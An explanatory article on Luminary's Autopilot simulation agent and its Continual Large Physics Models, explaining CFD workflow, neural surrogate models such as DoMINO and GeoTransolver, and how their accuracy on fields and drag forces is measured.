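# Luminary Autopilot and Continual Large Physics Models

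## What Luminary announced, and the engineering work it is meant to automate

Luminary is a software company in San Mateo, California. Engineers use its programs to predict how a product will behave before anyone builds it, such as how air will flow over a wing or how a car body will crumple in a crash. On November 17, 2026, the company presented two products at its own event, Physics AI DevDay. Autopilot is a tool in which an AI agent carries out simulation studies for engineers. Continual Large Physics Models are neural networks that predict the results of such simulations, and users can keep training them as new data arrive. Luminary built the models on software libraries from the chip maker NVIDIA. It remains unclear who may use the two products, when they become available, what they cost, and how engineers outside the company have received them.

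Engineering simulation relies on solvers, programs that compute physical quantities, such as air pressure, by solving the governing equations numerically. A solver works on a mesh, which divides a shape and the space around it into small cells, and computes a set of values for each cell. Using solvers for liquids and gases is called computational fluid dynamics (CFD), but solvers also handle other kinds of physics. Tegler (2026), in *Physics AI Models Have Potential to Speed Weapon Development*, quotes Juan Alonso, Luminary's co-founder and chief technology officer, who lists airflow, heat transfer, electromagnetics and structural analysis.

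A surrogate model is a fast model trained on solver results to predict what the solver would give for a new case. Most surrogates are now neural networks, and the industry sells them as "Physics AI". Luminary Cloud's *Luminary Launches New Physics AI Prediction Demo* compares the solver to a chef who slowly follows a recipe, and the surrogate to a chef who cooks quickly by intuition. The comparison is fair, and it also suggests the surrogate's weak point, which is that its predictions depend on the cases it was trained on, much as a chef's intuition depends on the dishes the chef has cooked before.

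An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reacting to their results. In a simulation study, the tools are programs that engineers otherwise run by hand, such as the mesh generator, the solver and the plotting software. Of the two products, the surrogate model saves computing time, while the agent saves the hours a person spends setting up runs and checking them. How much each is worth depends on how a study's time is divided between computing and this manual work.

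### From a cloud solver to "Physics AI"

Luminary began with a solver. N47, a venture capital firm that invested in Luminary, dates the company to 2019 and lists Pete Schlampp and Alonso, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University, as the people building it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Luminary Cloud raises $72M to advance AI-driven physical product design* (2025), the company came into public view around March 2024, promising that its cloud service could run simulations up to 100 times faster than a desktop computer.

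The speed comes largely from graphics processing units (GPUs), which are also used to train neural networks. A flow solver repeats nearly the same arithmetic in millions of cells, and a GPU performs thousands of these operations at once. Few engineering departments own many GPUs, so Luminary runs them in data centres and customers use the solver through a web browser. Engineering simulation had been slow to move to the cloud. SiliconANGLE attributes this to high performance requirements, worries about security and control, and the settled habits of established industries.

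On its website in 2025 the firm, then still called Luminary Cloud, advertised results from three customers. Mueller Co., which makes valves and hydrants, avoided $100,000 of potential prototyping costs and two months of predicted engineering time. Joby Aviation, which develops electric air taxis, reported a tenfold gain in its engineers' productivity. Piper Aircraft reported a 336-fold speedup, since it could set up and run a complete simulation in half an hour, while preparing a mesh alone took seven days with other tools.

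The Piper figure counts seven days round the clock, since 168 hours divided by half an hour is 336. If Piper's engineers spent seven working days of eight hours, the ratio falls to 112. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out the time the older solver took, because it sets a whole study against mesh preparation alone. The website does not give the shape Piper simulated or the size of the mesh, so nobody could repeat the comparison. The example does suggest that the time had gone into preparation, before any solver had started.

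In September 2025 Luminary raised $72 million in a Series B round. N47 led the round, and Sutter Hill Ventures and NVentures, NVIDIA's venture capital arm, took part. SiliconANGLE describes the round as also marking a change of direction. Luminary said it would spend the money on Physics AI research and on a marketing and sales team for manufacturers. It argued that the technology could matter as much to manufacturing as generative AI had to office work. By then it had released surrogate models under the name SHIFT, one for sport utility vehicles with Honda and one for aircraft wings with Otto Aviation. It had also released two tools that point towards Autopilot. One was a server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets language models call outside programs. The other was a notebook with an AI assistant, where engineers could try out workflows and process results.

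Luminary's new plan still included its solver. When the company released three more models for defence work at an aerospace conference in January 2026, Alonso said that they "are intended to complement simulation technology". Aerospace America's *Advancing the Field* (2026) quotes him as promising answers in less than a second where a simulation takes hours. He credited the speed in part to the very large data sets that Luminary's GPU solvers can produce. The solver had thus become a source of training data for the faster surrogate. The announcements collected in Distill Intelligence's *Luminary launches SHIFT-Crash Physics AI model* show the company using the shorter name Luminary from March 2026.

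NVIDIA is an investor in Luminary and supplies the libraries beneath the new models. NVIDIA's *One Giant Leap for AI Physics* states that the chip maker's AI physics models power Luminary's platform, and describes a joint project with the defence contractor Northrop Grumman on nozzles for spacecraft thrusters. Northrop Grumman used NVIDIA's libraries to speed up its CFD solver, generated a large set of nozzle simulations, and built a surrogate from them on Luminary's platform. Distill Intelligence also lists Luminary among the companies that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, singled out at NVIDIA's 2026 conference. His praise cannot count as an outside assessment, because NVIDIA is a shareholder and supplier.

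Other companies were also turning to agents. *Nvidia expands engineers' toolkit* (Gibson, 2026) reported that NVIDIA extended its Agent Toolkit for engineering in July 2026. It added PhysicsNeMo, its framework for training neural networks on physical data, and its CUDA-X libraries, which speed up calculations on GPUs, in a form that agents can call directly. Any software firm could use the same components. Siemens, which sells competing engineering software, has described a prototype for its design program NX. A designer finishes a part, states the requirements in ordinary language and asks for a check, and an agent then takes over.

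### A simulation study of a wing, step by step

One example of the work these agents are meant to take over is improving the wing of a small propeller aircraft. The wing is 10 metres from tip to tip and 1.6 metres from front to back, and the aircraft flies at 60 metres per second near sea level. An engineer wants to know the wing's lift and drag, and then to change its shape to reduce the drag.

The study starts with a computer-aided design (CAD) model of the wing, which the design department drew for manufacture. The model contains rivets, hinge gaps and access panels, and some of its surfaces fail to meet by a fraction of a millimetre. The mesh generator needs a closed surface, so the engineer seals the gaps and deletes details that hardly affect the flow. Choosing which details to delete takes experience. For example, a row of rivet heads barely changes the lift, but near the front of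 a very smooth wing it can make the thin layer of air along the surface turbulent, which increases drag.

To build the mesh, the engineer next encloses the wing in a large volume of air, whose outer edge lies dozens of wing widths away so that it does not disturb the flow. A program then fills the volume with cells, which can be metres across far from the wing but must be extremely thin at its surface. Air sticks to the skin of the wing, and its speed rises from zero to that of the surrounding flow within a boundary layer, which is two or three centimetres thick at the rear edge of this wing. Friction depends on how steeply the speed rises right at the skin, and the first layer of cells must be about seven thousandths of a millimetre high to capture that slope directly.

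A typical mesh for such a wing has millions or tens of millions of cells. The engineer packs them more densely around the front edge, at the tip, where a vortex forms, and in the wake, because too few cells in these places would blur the flow. Using that density everywhere would make the run too expensive, and badly stretched or skewed cells can make the solver fail. Siemens reports that in many organisations this preparatory work takes more hours than the solver does, which agrees with Piper's experience, though both accounts come from companies that sell automation. Luminary offered automatic meshing well before Autopilot, so its agent starts with part of this step already automated.

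The engineer then chooses the physics. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Air that enters a cell must either leave it or raise the density inside. The air in a cell speeds up, slows down or turns only when momentum flows in or out or when pressure and friction act on it. The energy in a cell changes only through heat, the work done by those forces, and the energy that the flow carries in or out. A solver writes out these balances for every cell. Because whatever leaves one cell enters its neighbour, the solver has to satisfy all the balances together.

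Turbulence makes this take a lot of computation. Fast-moving air breaks up into eddies, which break up into smaller and smaller ones until friction within the air turns their motion into heat. The range of eddy sizes grows with the Reynolds number, which is speed times length times air density, divided by the air's viscosity. For this wing it is about 6.4 million. By a standard rough estimate, the number of cells needed to capture every eddy grows as the Reynolds number to the power 9/4, and the total computation grows roughly as its cube. Doubling the speed therefore multiplies the cells by nearly five and the computation by eight. The same estimate gives about two million billion cells for this modest wing, far more than any computer can hold in memory.

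Engineers therefore compute less than the full flow. The usual method averages the equations over time, which leaves a smooth mean flow without individual eddies. The averaged equations contain an extra term for the eddies' effect on the mean flow, but they don't determine its value. A turbulence model approximates this term, and researchers have tuned the approximation against experiments. It usually works well for a wing in cruise, where the air follows the surface closely, but can be badly wrong near stall, where the air breaks away from the upper surface. Another method takes more computation because it computes the large eddies and approximates only the small ones. Choosing between the two methods is one of the main decisions in a study that needs an expert. The choice also matters for surrogate models, because a network trained on averaged simulations learns their errors too.

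The solver also needs boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the edges of the mesh. The engineer sets the speed, direction, pressure and temperature of the oncoming air at the outer edge, and sets the air's velocity to zero at the surface of the wing. If the aircraft is flying straight ahead, the flow is the same on its left and right sides, so the engineer can place a plane of symmetry down the middle and simulate only one half. Mistakes at this stage are easy to make and hard to notice. For example, an engineer who simulates half a wing but divides the force by the area of the whole wing gets half the correct lift coefficient, even though the pictures of the flow look right.

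The solver then starts from a guess, often a uniform stream of air, for which the balances in most cells do not add up. It corrects the values a little, checks again, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. A run can take minutes or days, depending on the mesh, the method and the hardware. This is the only step that a faster chip speeds up directly, and the one that a surrogate model replaces.

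When the run stops, the engineer has to decide whether it has converged, meaning that further corrections would no longer change the answer. Solvers report the residual, which is the imbalance left in the cells, and engineers like to see it fall by several powers of ten while lift and drag settle to steady values. Sometimes the residual and forces keep oscillating instead. The engineer often can't tell from the numbers alone whether the cause is a poor cell in the mesh or a flow that really is unsteady, with vortices peeling off the wing one after another. If the flow is unsteady, a method that solves for a steady answer was the wrong choice.

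A converged run can still be inaccurate, because its answer is right only for that particular mesh. Careful engineers repeat the run on a finer mesh and compare the results. Halving the cell size in all three directions produces eight times as many cells, so the check takes much more computation than the original run, and a team under pressure is tempted to skip it. Such checks are part of verification, which means confirming that the program solved the equations correctly. Validation means checking that the result matches reality, which requires measurements from a wind tunnel or from flight.

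The solver calculates lift and drag by adding up the forces from pressure and friction over every patch of the wing's surface. The part of the total force at right angles to the oncoming air is lift, and the part along it is drag. To compare wings of different sizes, engineers convert each force to a coefficient by dividing it by half the product of air density, speed squared and wing area. For this wing, the divisor is about 34,600 newtons. An aircraft of 1,100 kilograms needs about 10,800 newtons of lift to stay level, which gives a lift coefficient of 0.31.

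Drag is harder to predict than lift. On a good wing it is a small fraction of the lift, and much of it is what remains after large pressures on the front and rear of the wing nearly cancel, so a small error in those pressures causes a large error in drag. Aircraft designers measure drag coefficients in counts of one ten-thousandth, and one count here corresponds to about 3.5 newtons, the weight of 350 grams. Designers may choose between two shapes based on a difference of a few counts, so a method that predicts lift very well can still be of little use for that choice.

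After seeing the result, the engineer changes the shape and starts again. Testing fifty candidate wings, each at ten angles to the air and three speeds, takes 1,500 runs. At one hour per run, a single machine would need about two months. A trained surrogate model that gives an answer every second would finish in 25 minutes. Neither estimate includes the time people spend repairing shapes, remaking meshes and investigating failed runs. The surrogate must also first be trained on simulations; Luminary's crash model took 5,000, according to Distill Intelligence's summary.

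People who can do that work well are scarce. Siemens' *Your next colleague is an agent* estimates that 3 to 5 million people worldwide routinely use engineering simulation tools, while 30 to 50 million designers, architects and product engineers want the results and have to wait for a specialist's time. Siemens is a vendor describing a market it hopes to win, so the ten-to-one ratio is best taken loosely. The piece is more useful on what specialists know: which solver suits the problem, how fine the mesh has to be, and when a plausible result is dangerously wrong. A script can already start 1,500 runs unattended, but an agent that takes over the study also has to notice the half-wing with the wrong reference area, and the drag that would have changed by ten counts on a finer mesh.

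## How a neural network learns to stand in for a physics solver

In the wing study, a surrogate model replaces only the solver run. Given the same inputs, it must return nearly the same output as the solver. The inputs are a shape and the operating conditions, such as the speed of the air and the angle at which it meets the wing. The output is a field, meaning a value at every point of some region, such as the pressure at each point on the wing's skin, the velocity at each point in the air, or the temperature at each point inside a brake disc. The network is a function $f_\theta(x; G, c)$, where $G$ is the shape, $c$ the operating conditions, $x$ the point where the engineer wants a value, and $\theta$ the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

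Before training, engineers run the solver on many cases and store the results. Training then searches for the weights that make the average squared error, or loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{j=1}^{M_i}\left\| f_\theta(x_{ij};G_i,c_i)-u_i(x_{ij})\right\|^2$$

$N$ is the number of solved cases, indexed by $i$. Case $i$ has $M_i$ points for comparison, and $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th of them. The solver's value at that point is $u_i(x_{ij})$. The double bars give the size of the difference between the prediction and the solver's value, which for a velocity is the length of the difference between two vectors. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one error of 20 pascals counts as much as four errors of 10.

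The training program starts from random weights. It computes the loss on a few cases, uses calculus to find how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

The formula includes no measurements of real air, so even a network with zero loss would only match the solver on the training cases. The loss is also an average, so it doesn't limit the error on any particular new shape. Engineers therefore hold back some of the solved cases as a test set and measure the error on them after training.

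In practice, researchers adapt the formula to their problem. In *DoMINO*, Ranade, Nabian and colleagues (2025) describe a network they built at NVIDIA to predict the airflow around cars. They compute the loss separately for each variable and add the results. For the car's surface, they also add a second version of the loss that accounts for the area of each cell, because a pressure error on a large panel changes the force on the car more than the same error on a small piece of trim. Such a simulation has far too many cells to process at once, so each of the 500 passes through the data uses a fresh random sample of points.

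### Physics-informed networks and models that predict one number

A physics-informed neural network has a different objective. Its loss penalises predictions that violate the governing equations, and it can do so even where no solver result exists. At the speed of a car, air hardly compresses, so conservation of mass requires that as much air leaves any small region as enters it. In symbols, the divergence of the velocity $v$ has to be zero, which gives the penalty

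$$L_{\text{mass}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\nabla\cdot v_\theta(x_k)\right)^2$$

The program picks $K$ points. At each one, it computes how fast each component of the predicted velocity changes along its own direction, adds the three rates, and squares the sum. Similar terms penalize violations of momentum conservation and of the boundary conditions. In its basic form, such a network needs no library of solved cases, because it finds the flow for one shape by reducing these penalties. It has to be retrained for each new shape, so it is closer to a solver than to a surrogate.

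An engineer can also combine the two objectives by multiplying the penalty by a number that sets how much the equations count, then adding the result to the data loss. Ranade and colleagues describe an earlier car model in which Chen and Akasaka (2021) included a penalty for violating conservation of mass. DoMINO learned from solver results alone, and its developers left such penalties for future work. A little air may therefore appear or disappear between neighbouring points in a DoMINO prediction, and training discourages this only because the solver's own results conserve mass. The name "Physics AI" can mislead buyers into assuming that such a model contains the equations.

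A model that predicts only one number from the shape, such as the drag coefficient, is much simpler. But each simulation takes a lot of computation and gives such a model just one number to learn from, while it gives a field model millions of values. Many of those values are nearly the same as their neighbours, so the field model's advantage is real but smaller than the count suggests. A field also shows the engineer where on the car the drag arises. Jacob and colleagues (2021) combined the two approaches in a network that predicted the flow on a three-dimensional grid and the drag coefficient through a separate branch. The predicted flow also implies a drag value, which can differ from the one the branch predicts.

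### PhysicsNeMo and Apollo

NVIDIA's PhysicsNeMo is an open-source Python library for building and training such networks. It runs on PyTorch, the general framework most AI researchers use, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets companies build commercial products on it. NVIDIA still called it Modulus at the time of the DoMINO work.

The work begins with a dataset such as DrivAerML, which is public and used in several of NVIDIA's papers. It contains simulations of 500 variants of one saloon car. Each case has a triangulated surface of about 300,000 points, a file with the pressure and friction on about 10 million surface cells, and a file with the flow in about 150 million cells of air. DoMINO predicts five values in each cell of air: three components of velocity, the pressure, and a measure of turbulence. Those five values take up about 3 gigabytes per car, or 1.5 terabytes for the whole set, not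 counting the cells' positions. PhysicsNeMo has routines that read in the shapes and feed the data to the GPUs.

Someone still has to choose the data. Ranade and colleagues kept only the air from one car length ahead of the vehicle to two car lengths behind it. They set aside a tenth of the cars for testing and made sure about a fifth of these had drag outside the range of the training cars. The simulations also need to be checked, because a run that never converged gives the network wrong data to learn from.

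The engineer then chooses an architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside the network. NVIDIA's PhysicsNeMo library includes physics-informed networks; graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring mesh points; and neural operators, which learn to turn one whole function into another. Each comes with worked examples that users can adapt. Because the architectures are in one library, researchers can train several on the same data and compare them.

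Training can spread over many GPUs in two ways. In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a full copy of the network and works on different cases, and the program averages the weight changes after each step. This shortens training but does not help when a single case is too big for one GPU. Model-parallel training divides the work on one case among several GPUs, which must exchange intermediate results. NVIDIA says developers can train on a mesh of 50 million points this way "quite easily". That is a third of the cells in the mesh for one DrivAerML car, which helps explain why DoMINO learns from random samples of points.

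A company can use PhysicsNeMo to train a model from scratch. Apollo, which NVIDIA presented at the SC25 supercomputing conference in 2025, is a family of open models meant to save part of that work. NVIDIA promised "checkpoints", the stored weights of networks it has already trained, along with reference workflows for further training, prediction and benchmarking. A company that starts from a checkpoint adjusts weights that already fit related cases. The planned models cover fluid flow, structures, electromagnetics, weather, chip manufacture and problems that combine several kinds of physics, such as nuclear fusion. NVIDIA named Luminary among the firms that intended to train and deploy technology with Apollo, but the models were still "coming soon".

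The same announcement also describes using a surrogate alongside the solver. Synopsys, a maker of engineering software, uses the surrogate's prediction as the solver's first guess. The solver then corrects the guess as usual, so an error in the surrogate mainly makes the solver take longer.

The Continual Large Physics Models likely use NVIDIA's PhysicsNeMo library, but this is not certain. According to Luminary Cloud's *SHIFT*, the company's earlier model for sport utility vehicles, SHIFT-SUV, is a DoMINO network from PhysicsNeMo. The National Training and Simulation Association (NTSA) quotes a Northrop Grumman spokesman who gave Luminary's use of PhysicsNeMo as a reason for his company's interest. But the new models could have a different architecture from SHIFT-SUV or start from an Apollo checkpoint.

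### DoMINO: the shape near each point

A car's whole shape affects the air around it, but the flow just behind a door mirror depends mostly on the mirror. A single summary of the entire car is too coarse to capture the mirror's edge. DoMINO encodes the entire car, then extracts the part of that encoding near the point where it is predicting the flow.

The program first places two boxes, one fitted tightly around the car and a larger one around the surrounding air, and fills each with a regular grid. For every grid point in the inner box, it collects the points on the car's surface that lie within a certain radius, which is called a ball query. A small neural network converts their positions and distances into a list of numbers that describes the nearby shape. The program repeats this with several radii. A small radius captures fine details such as the edge of the mirror, and a large one carries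 information about the body to grid points farther away.

The car disturbs air well beyond its surface, so this information must then reach the outer box. Further ball queries carry part of it there. The rest passes through a convolutional network, which repeatedly mixes the numbers at each grid point with those of its neighbours. The program also records each grid point's distance from the car's surface, with a sign that shows whether the point is inside or outside the car.

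Suppose the engineer asks for the air velocity ten centimetres behind the mirror. The program takes a small block of the grid around that query point and condenses it into a local description of the shape. It also picks several random points nearby. Together with the query point, these resemble the stencil of a conventional solver, which is the set of neighbouring cells used in one cell's calculation. For each point in the group, another network combines the local description with the point's position and distance from the car to predict a velocity. The program then averages these predictions, giving more weight to nearer points. Pressure and the other variables each have their own final network, but all use the same description of the car.

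DoMINO can predict values at any set of points, in batches of any size, so a new car needs no volume mesh. Engineers therefore skip the laborious meshing step as well as the solver run. Ranade and colleagues tested this by predicting pressure and friction on the solver's surface mesh and then on 10 million points spread evenly over the car. The drag forces they calculated from the two sets matched the simulated ones equally well.

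The fields themselves were less accurate. On the test cars, the error in surface pressure was 15 percent of the pressure's overall size, or 12 percent with each cell weighted by its area, so the small cells had the worst errors. Friction along the car was off by 21 percent, or 13 percent with the weighting. For the sideways and vertical components of the air's velocity, which are small in most places, the error was about half their overall size. The team also saw odd patterns near the edges of the outer box and could not explain them.

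Predictions were better for drag, for which Ranade and colleagues report a coefficient of determination, $R^2$, of 0.96 between predicted and simulated values. $R^2$ is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the simulated values, so a perfect prediction scores 1. A score of 0.96 means the typical error is about a fifth of the standard deviation of drag among the test cars. Since drag in this dataset runs from roughly 300 to 600 newtons, the predictions are accurate enough to tell a sleek car from a blunt one.

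### GeoTransolver: attention on an irregular mesh

Most language models are transformers, whose central operation is attention. Attention compares every element of the input with every other element and updates each one using information from the relevant ones. This suits fluid flow, where the shape of the nose can affect the wake several metres behind. But with 200,000 points, each layer would need 40 billion comparisons.

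Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Transolver*, reduced the number by sorting the points into a small set of groups, or slices. The network learns how to divide each point among the slices, and then describes each slice by a weighted average:

$$z_s=\frac{\sum_i w_{is}\,h_i}{\sum_i w_{is}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of numbers that describes point $i$, $w_{is}$ is the share of point $i$ that belongs to slice $s$, and $z_s$ is the description of the slice. Attention then runs only between slices, so 128 slices require 16,384 comparisons, however many points the mesh has. Each point then gets back information from the slices in proportion to its shares. Wu and colleagues plotted the slices and found that each grouped points in similar physical states. They also found that attention between individual mesh points was close to a uniform average, which carries little information, while attention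 between slices was much more selective.

NVIDIA has since extended this design. In *GeoTransolver*, Adams, Ranade and colleagues (2025) argue that Transolver loses fine details of the shape, as well as information about operating conditions such as the angle of the airflow, because only its first layer receives them directly and each later layer works on the previous layer's output. GeoTransolver therefore prepares a separate summary of the shape and conditions, using ball queries like DoMINO's at up to six radii. Every layer uses this summary, and a learned number between 0 and 1 sets its weight relative to the layer's own attention.

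On the DrivAerML test cars, the best version had errors of 2.9 percent in surface pressure, 4.9 percent in friction and 4.0 percent in air velocity. These figures can't be compared directly with DoMINO's 15 percent, because Adams and colleagues add up absolute errors, whereas the earlier team squared them. They used the same measure for both networks on Luminary's public simulations of sport utility vehicles. For estate bodies, the velocity error was 8.1 percent with DoMINO, 1.9 percent with Transolver and 1.4 percent with GeoTransolver, so Transolver alone achieved most of the gain over DoMINO. GeoTransolver improved more on Transolver for Luminary's wings at half the speed of sound, with an error of 1.9 percent compared with 3.6 percent. DoMINO still predicted friction best on those wings.

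Adams and colleagues also varied the design to find out which parts helped. Going from one large radius to six cut the surface pressure error from 3.09 to 2.86 percent, but it also enlarged the network from 12 to 29 million weights, so a bigger network with a single radius might have done as well. The six radii also roughly double the time for each training step and each prediction. Raising the number of points that represent the car from 50,000 to 300,000 cut the error in air pressure from 11.1 to 3.1 percent with 20,000 query points, but increased it from 3.0 to 4.4 percent with 40,000. These swings suggest that a company adopting the architecture would have to tune it for its own data.

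Error percentages can also mislead. The surface pressure error on the sport utility vehicles was only 0.006 percent, about five hundred times lower than on the DrivAerML cars. The likely reason is that Luminary's files give absolute pressure, which includes the roughly 101,000 pascals of the atmosphere. If so, an error of 0.006 percent is about 6 pascals. Bringing the simulated air to a halt from 30 metres per second raises its pressure by only about 540 pascals. The error is about 1 percent of that rise, so the two results are similar in quality.

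The method can also model car crashes. Adams and colleagues trained GeoTransolver on 150 simulated frontal crashes of one car body, which differed only in the thickness of 33 front-end parts. The model predicted the position of each point of the metal throughout the 120 milliseconds of the crash. Its error was 1.3 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for Transolver, and fell to 0.9 percent when they replaced the slices with another efficient form of attention.

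### From a predicted field to a drag force

The drag coefficient from the wing study serves for cars too, with the frontal area in place of the wing area:

$$D=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho V^2 C_D A$$

$\rho$ is the density of the air, $V$ the speed, $C_D$ the drag coefficient and $A$ the frontal area, the size of the car's outline seen from the front. Take air of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, a speed of 40 metres per second, a coefficient of 0.30 and an area of 2.5 square metres. Half the density times the speed squared is 960 pascals, and multiplying by 0.30 and 2.5 gives 720 newtons. The formula cannot predict the drag of a new shape, because the coefficient has to come from somewhere. A field model supplies it as a solver does, from the forces on the surface:

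$$D=\sum_k \left[-(p_k-p_\infty)\,n_k+\tau_k\right]A_k$$

For each surface cell $k$, $p_k$ is the predicted pressure, $p_\infty$ the pressure of the undisturbed air, $\tau_k$ the friction in the direction of the airflow, and $A_k$ the cell's area. The number $n_k$ depends on the direction the cell faces. It is −1 if the cell faces straight into the wind, +1 if it faces straight backwards, and 0 for a flat roof. High pressure on the nose pushes the car back. Low pressure behind the car also adds drag, because it pushes the car forward less than undisturbed air would. On the curved front edges of the bonnet and roof, the air speeds up and its pressure drops, which pulls the car forward a little.

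The table reduces the car to four parts, with invented but plausible values that add up to 720 newtons. The last two columns show the drag a surrogate would predict if it got each of the three pressures wrong by 5 percent.

| Part of the car | Area | Pressure difference or friction | True force | Errors that cancel | Errors that add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose and windscreen | 1.5 m² facing forwards | +400 Pa | +600 N | +630 N | +630 N |
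| Curved front edges | 1.0 m² facing forwards | −350 Pa | −350 N | −367.5 N | −332.5 N |
| Rear | 2.5 m² facing backwards | −160 Pa | +400 N | +380 N | +420 N |
| Friction on the skin | 20 m² along the flow | 3.5 Pa | +70 N | +70 N | +70 N |
| Total drag | | | 720 N | 712.5 N | 787.5 N |

One prediction puts the drag 1 percent too low and the other puts it 9 percent too high, but their pressure errors have the same sizes and differ only in some of their signs. The training loss squares each error, so it is identical for both predictions, and training on the field alone does not favor the one with the more accurate drag.

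If the surrogate predicts 10 pascals too much everywhere, the errors cancel and the predicted drag stays the same, because the forward-facing and backward-facing areas of a closed body are equal. If it makes that error only at the rear, the predicted drag changes by 25 newtons, or 3.5 percent. Random errors also tend to average out over millions of cells, but a network's errors are rarely random from cell to cell, since neighbouring cells have nearly the same inputs. For instance, if it predicts the wrong place for the air to break away from the rear window, the pressure will be too high or too low over the whole panel.

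In the published results, a network's accuracy in predicting fields can be only loosely related to its accuracy in predicting forces. When Adams and colleagues enlarged GeoTransolver from 6 layers to 20, the surface pressure error fell by almost a fifth, while $R^2$ for drag stayed at 0.996. On Luminary's wings, every network they tested reached an $R^2$ of 1.0 for drag and lift after rounding, despite friction errors of 10 to 13 percent. On the estate-bodied vehicles, the same predicted fields gave an $R^2$ of 0.98 for drag but only 0.88 for lift, which the team attributes to sparse data in that range of lift.

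A high $R^2$ is also weak evidence that a surrogate can rank two nearly identical designs correctly. For the car in the table, one drag count (a change of 0.0001 in the drag coefficient) is 0.24 newtons. Even the fortunate prediction, which is only 1 percent off, misses by 31 counts. If the surrogate missed by the same amount for every design, it would still rank them correctly. But the researchers saw that the drag predicted by both DoMINO and GeoTransolver rose and fell between test cars with similar true drag.

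## What makes a physics model "large"

The name "large physics model" is based on "large language model". In a language model, "large" refers mainly to the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. Leading language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Physics models are far smaller; the six-radius version of GeoTransolver has 29 million. Companies that sell physics models often use "large" to refer instead to the amount of training data, the range of shapes and conditions a model covers, or its ability to take on a new problem with little extra training, and a model can be large in one of these senses but not another.

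Amounts of training data are hard to compare because vendors count different things. PhysicsX, a London company that also builds surrogate models, released an aerospace model called LGM-Aero in December 2024. Digital Engineering's *PhysicsX Unveils AI for Advanced Engineering* (2024) put the model's training data at more than 25 million shapes, while Aviation Week's *Physics-Based AI Promises To Accelerate Aerospace Design Optimization* gave tens of thousands of computations. Both can be true, since a network can learn what aircraft shapes look like without data on how air flows around them. If so, the training data included at least 250 shapes for every computation, and the model could learn physics only from the computations.

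More data does not always mean a wider range of designs either. If a designer can vary ten dimensions of a car, with three settings for each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible cars, and a thousand simulations cover less than 2 percent of them. A surrogate does not need every combination, because it can interpolate between similar shapes, but each further dimension still triples the number of possible cars. Erica Briscoe, a programme manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told Tegler that with more degrees of freedom "your design space explodes". A model may therefore predict a new car better after training on five hundred simulations of each of ten cars than on five thousand simulations of one.

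Transfer to new problems usually takes two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a broad dataset. In fine-tuning, engineers start from the pretrained weights and continue training on a smaller set of cases from the new problem. To find out whether pretraining helped, researchers train the same network from scratch on the same $n$ new cases and compare the errors:

$$G(n)=\frac{E_{\text{scratch}}(n)}{E_{\text{fine-tuned}}(n)}$$

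If $G$ is below 1, pretraining made the model worse, which researchers call negative transfer. An engineer who pays for solver runs would rather know how many runs pretraining saves at a given error, which can be quite different from $G$. If both errors fall in proportion to $n^{-b}$, pretraining cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of $G^{1/b}$. For example, if $b = 1/2$, a pretrained model with half the error needs only a quarter as many runs to match the error of a model trained from scratch.

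In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Robin Tuluie, the founder and chairman of PhysicsX, says that large language models learn from text, whereas large physics models learn from numerical physics data and then predict how aerodynamic or how strong a given shape is. He calls his company's models specialised, and says that they need smaller datasets of much higher quality and cost a fraction as much to train as language models. Tuluie's models are therefore not large by the standards of language models, but they resemble them in method, because a company pays to train the network once and then uses it for many inexpensive predictions.

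Others apply the name to quite narrow models. Genkina's *AI Models Trained on Physics Are Changing Engineering* describes General Motors' large physics model, which gives designers a drag coefficient in minutes instead of about two weeks. General Motors has separate models for different types of car, such as sport utility vehicles and saloons. BMW Group's *AI in crash simulations* says BMW uses a similar name, "Large Industry Models", for models trained on engineering data from its industry.

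It is unclear how many parameters Luminary's Continual Large Physics Models have, or how many simulations were used to train them. In its older material, the company emphasized transfer. It sold its SHIFT models as "foundation models", meaning they are trained broadly so that others can adapt them. Luminary tells customers to generate simulations of their own designs, fine-tune a SHIFT model on them, and use it for predictions. It promises that this takes hours instead of months and needs less data than training from scratch, but doesn't say how much less.

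### The SHIFT models

Luminary's earlier models differ a great deal in how much the company has disclosed about them.

| Model | Products covered | Training simulations | Architecture | Reported error | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT-SUV | Variants of one sport utility vehicle | About 1,000 at launch, time-resolved airflow | DoMINO | Unclear | Non-commercial licence; 99 cases free for any use |
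| SHIFT-Wing | Wings close to the speed of sound | Unclear | NVIDIA technology, type unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Northrop Grumman nozzle model | Nozzles for spacecraft thrusters | Airflow simulations by Northrop Grumman, number unclear | NVIDIA models, type unclear | "High accuracy" | Unclear |
| SHIFT-CCA, SHIFT-Submarine, SHIFT-Pump | Drone aircraft, submarines, pumps | Thousands to hundreds of thousands per SHIFT dataset | Unclear | Within 1 percent, depending on the data | Luminary planned to open at least two |
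| SHIFT-Crash | One car, the 2010 Toyota Yaris | 5,000 crashes | Unclear | Under 3 percent | Unclear |

For SHIFT-SUV, Luminary began with AeroSUV, a generic research vehicle, and produced new shapes by changing its dimensions. It simulated each one with detached eddy simulation, a time-resolved method that computes the large eddies away from the body and averages the turbulence close to its surface. The method suits the unsteady wake behind a tall, blunt car. According to Just Auto, Luminary trained the first version on around 1,000 simulations and planned to reach 25,000 by the end of the year. It is unclear whether Luminary reached that target, but it has nevertheless advertised SHIFT-SUV as the "largest foundation model for SUV aerodynamics".

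Anyone can download 99 of the simulations, without the data on airflow around the car, and use them for any purpose. Luminary Cloud supplies the full dataset and the model on request, under a licence that forbids commercial use. A carmaker can therefore try out SHIFT-SUV, but needs an agreement with Luminary before using it on a car it plans to sell. The open data has still been useful to researchers. GeoTransolver's gains over DoMINO on Luminary's vehicles came from a better architecture and required no new simulations.

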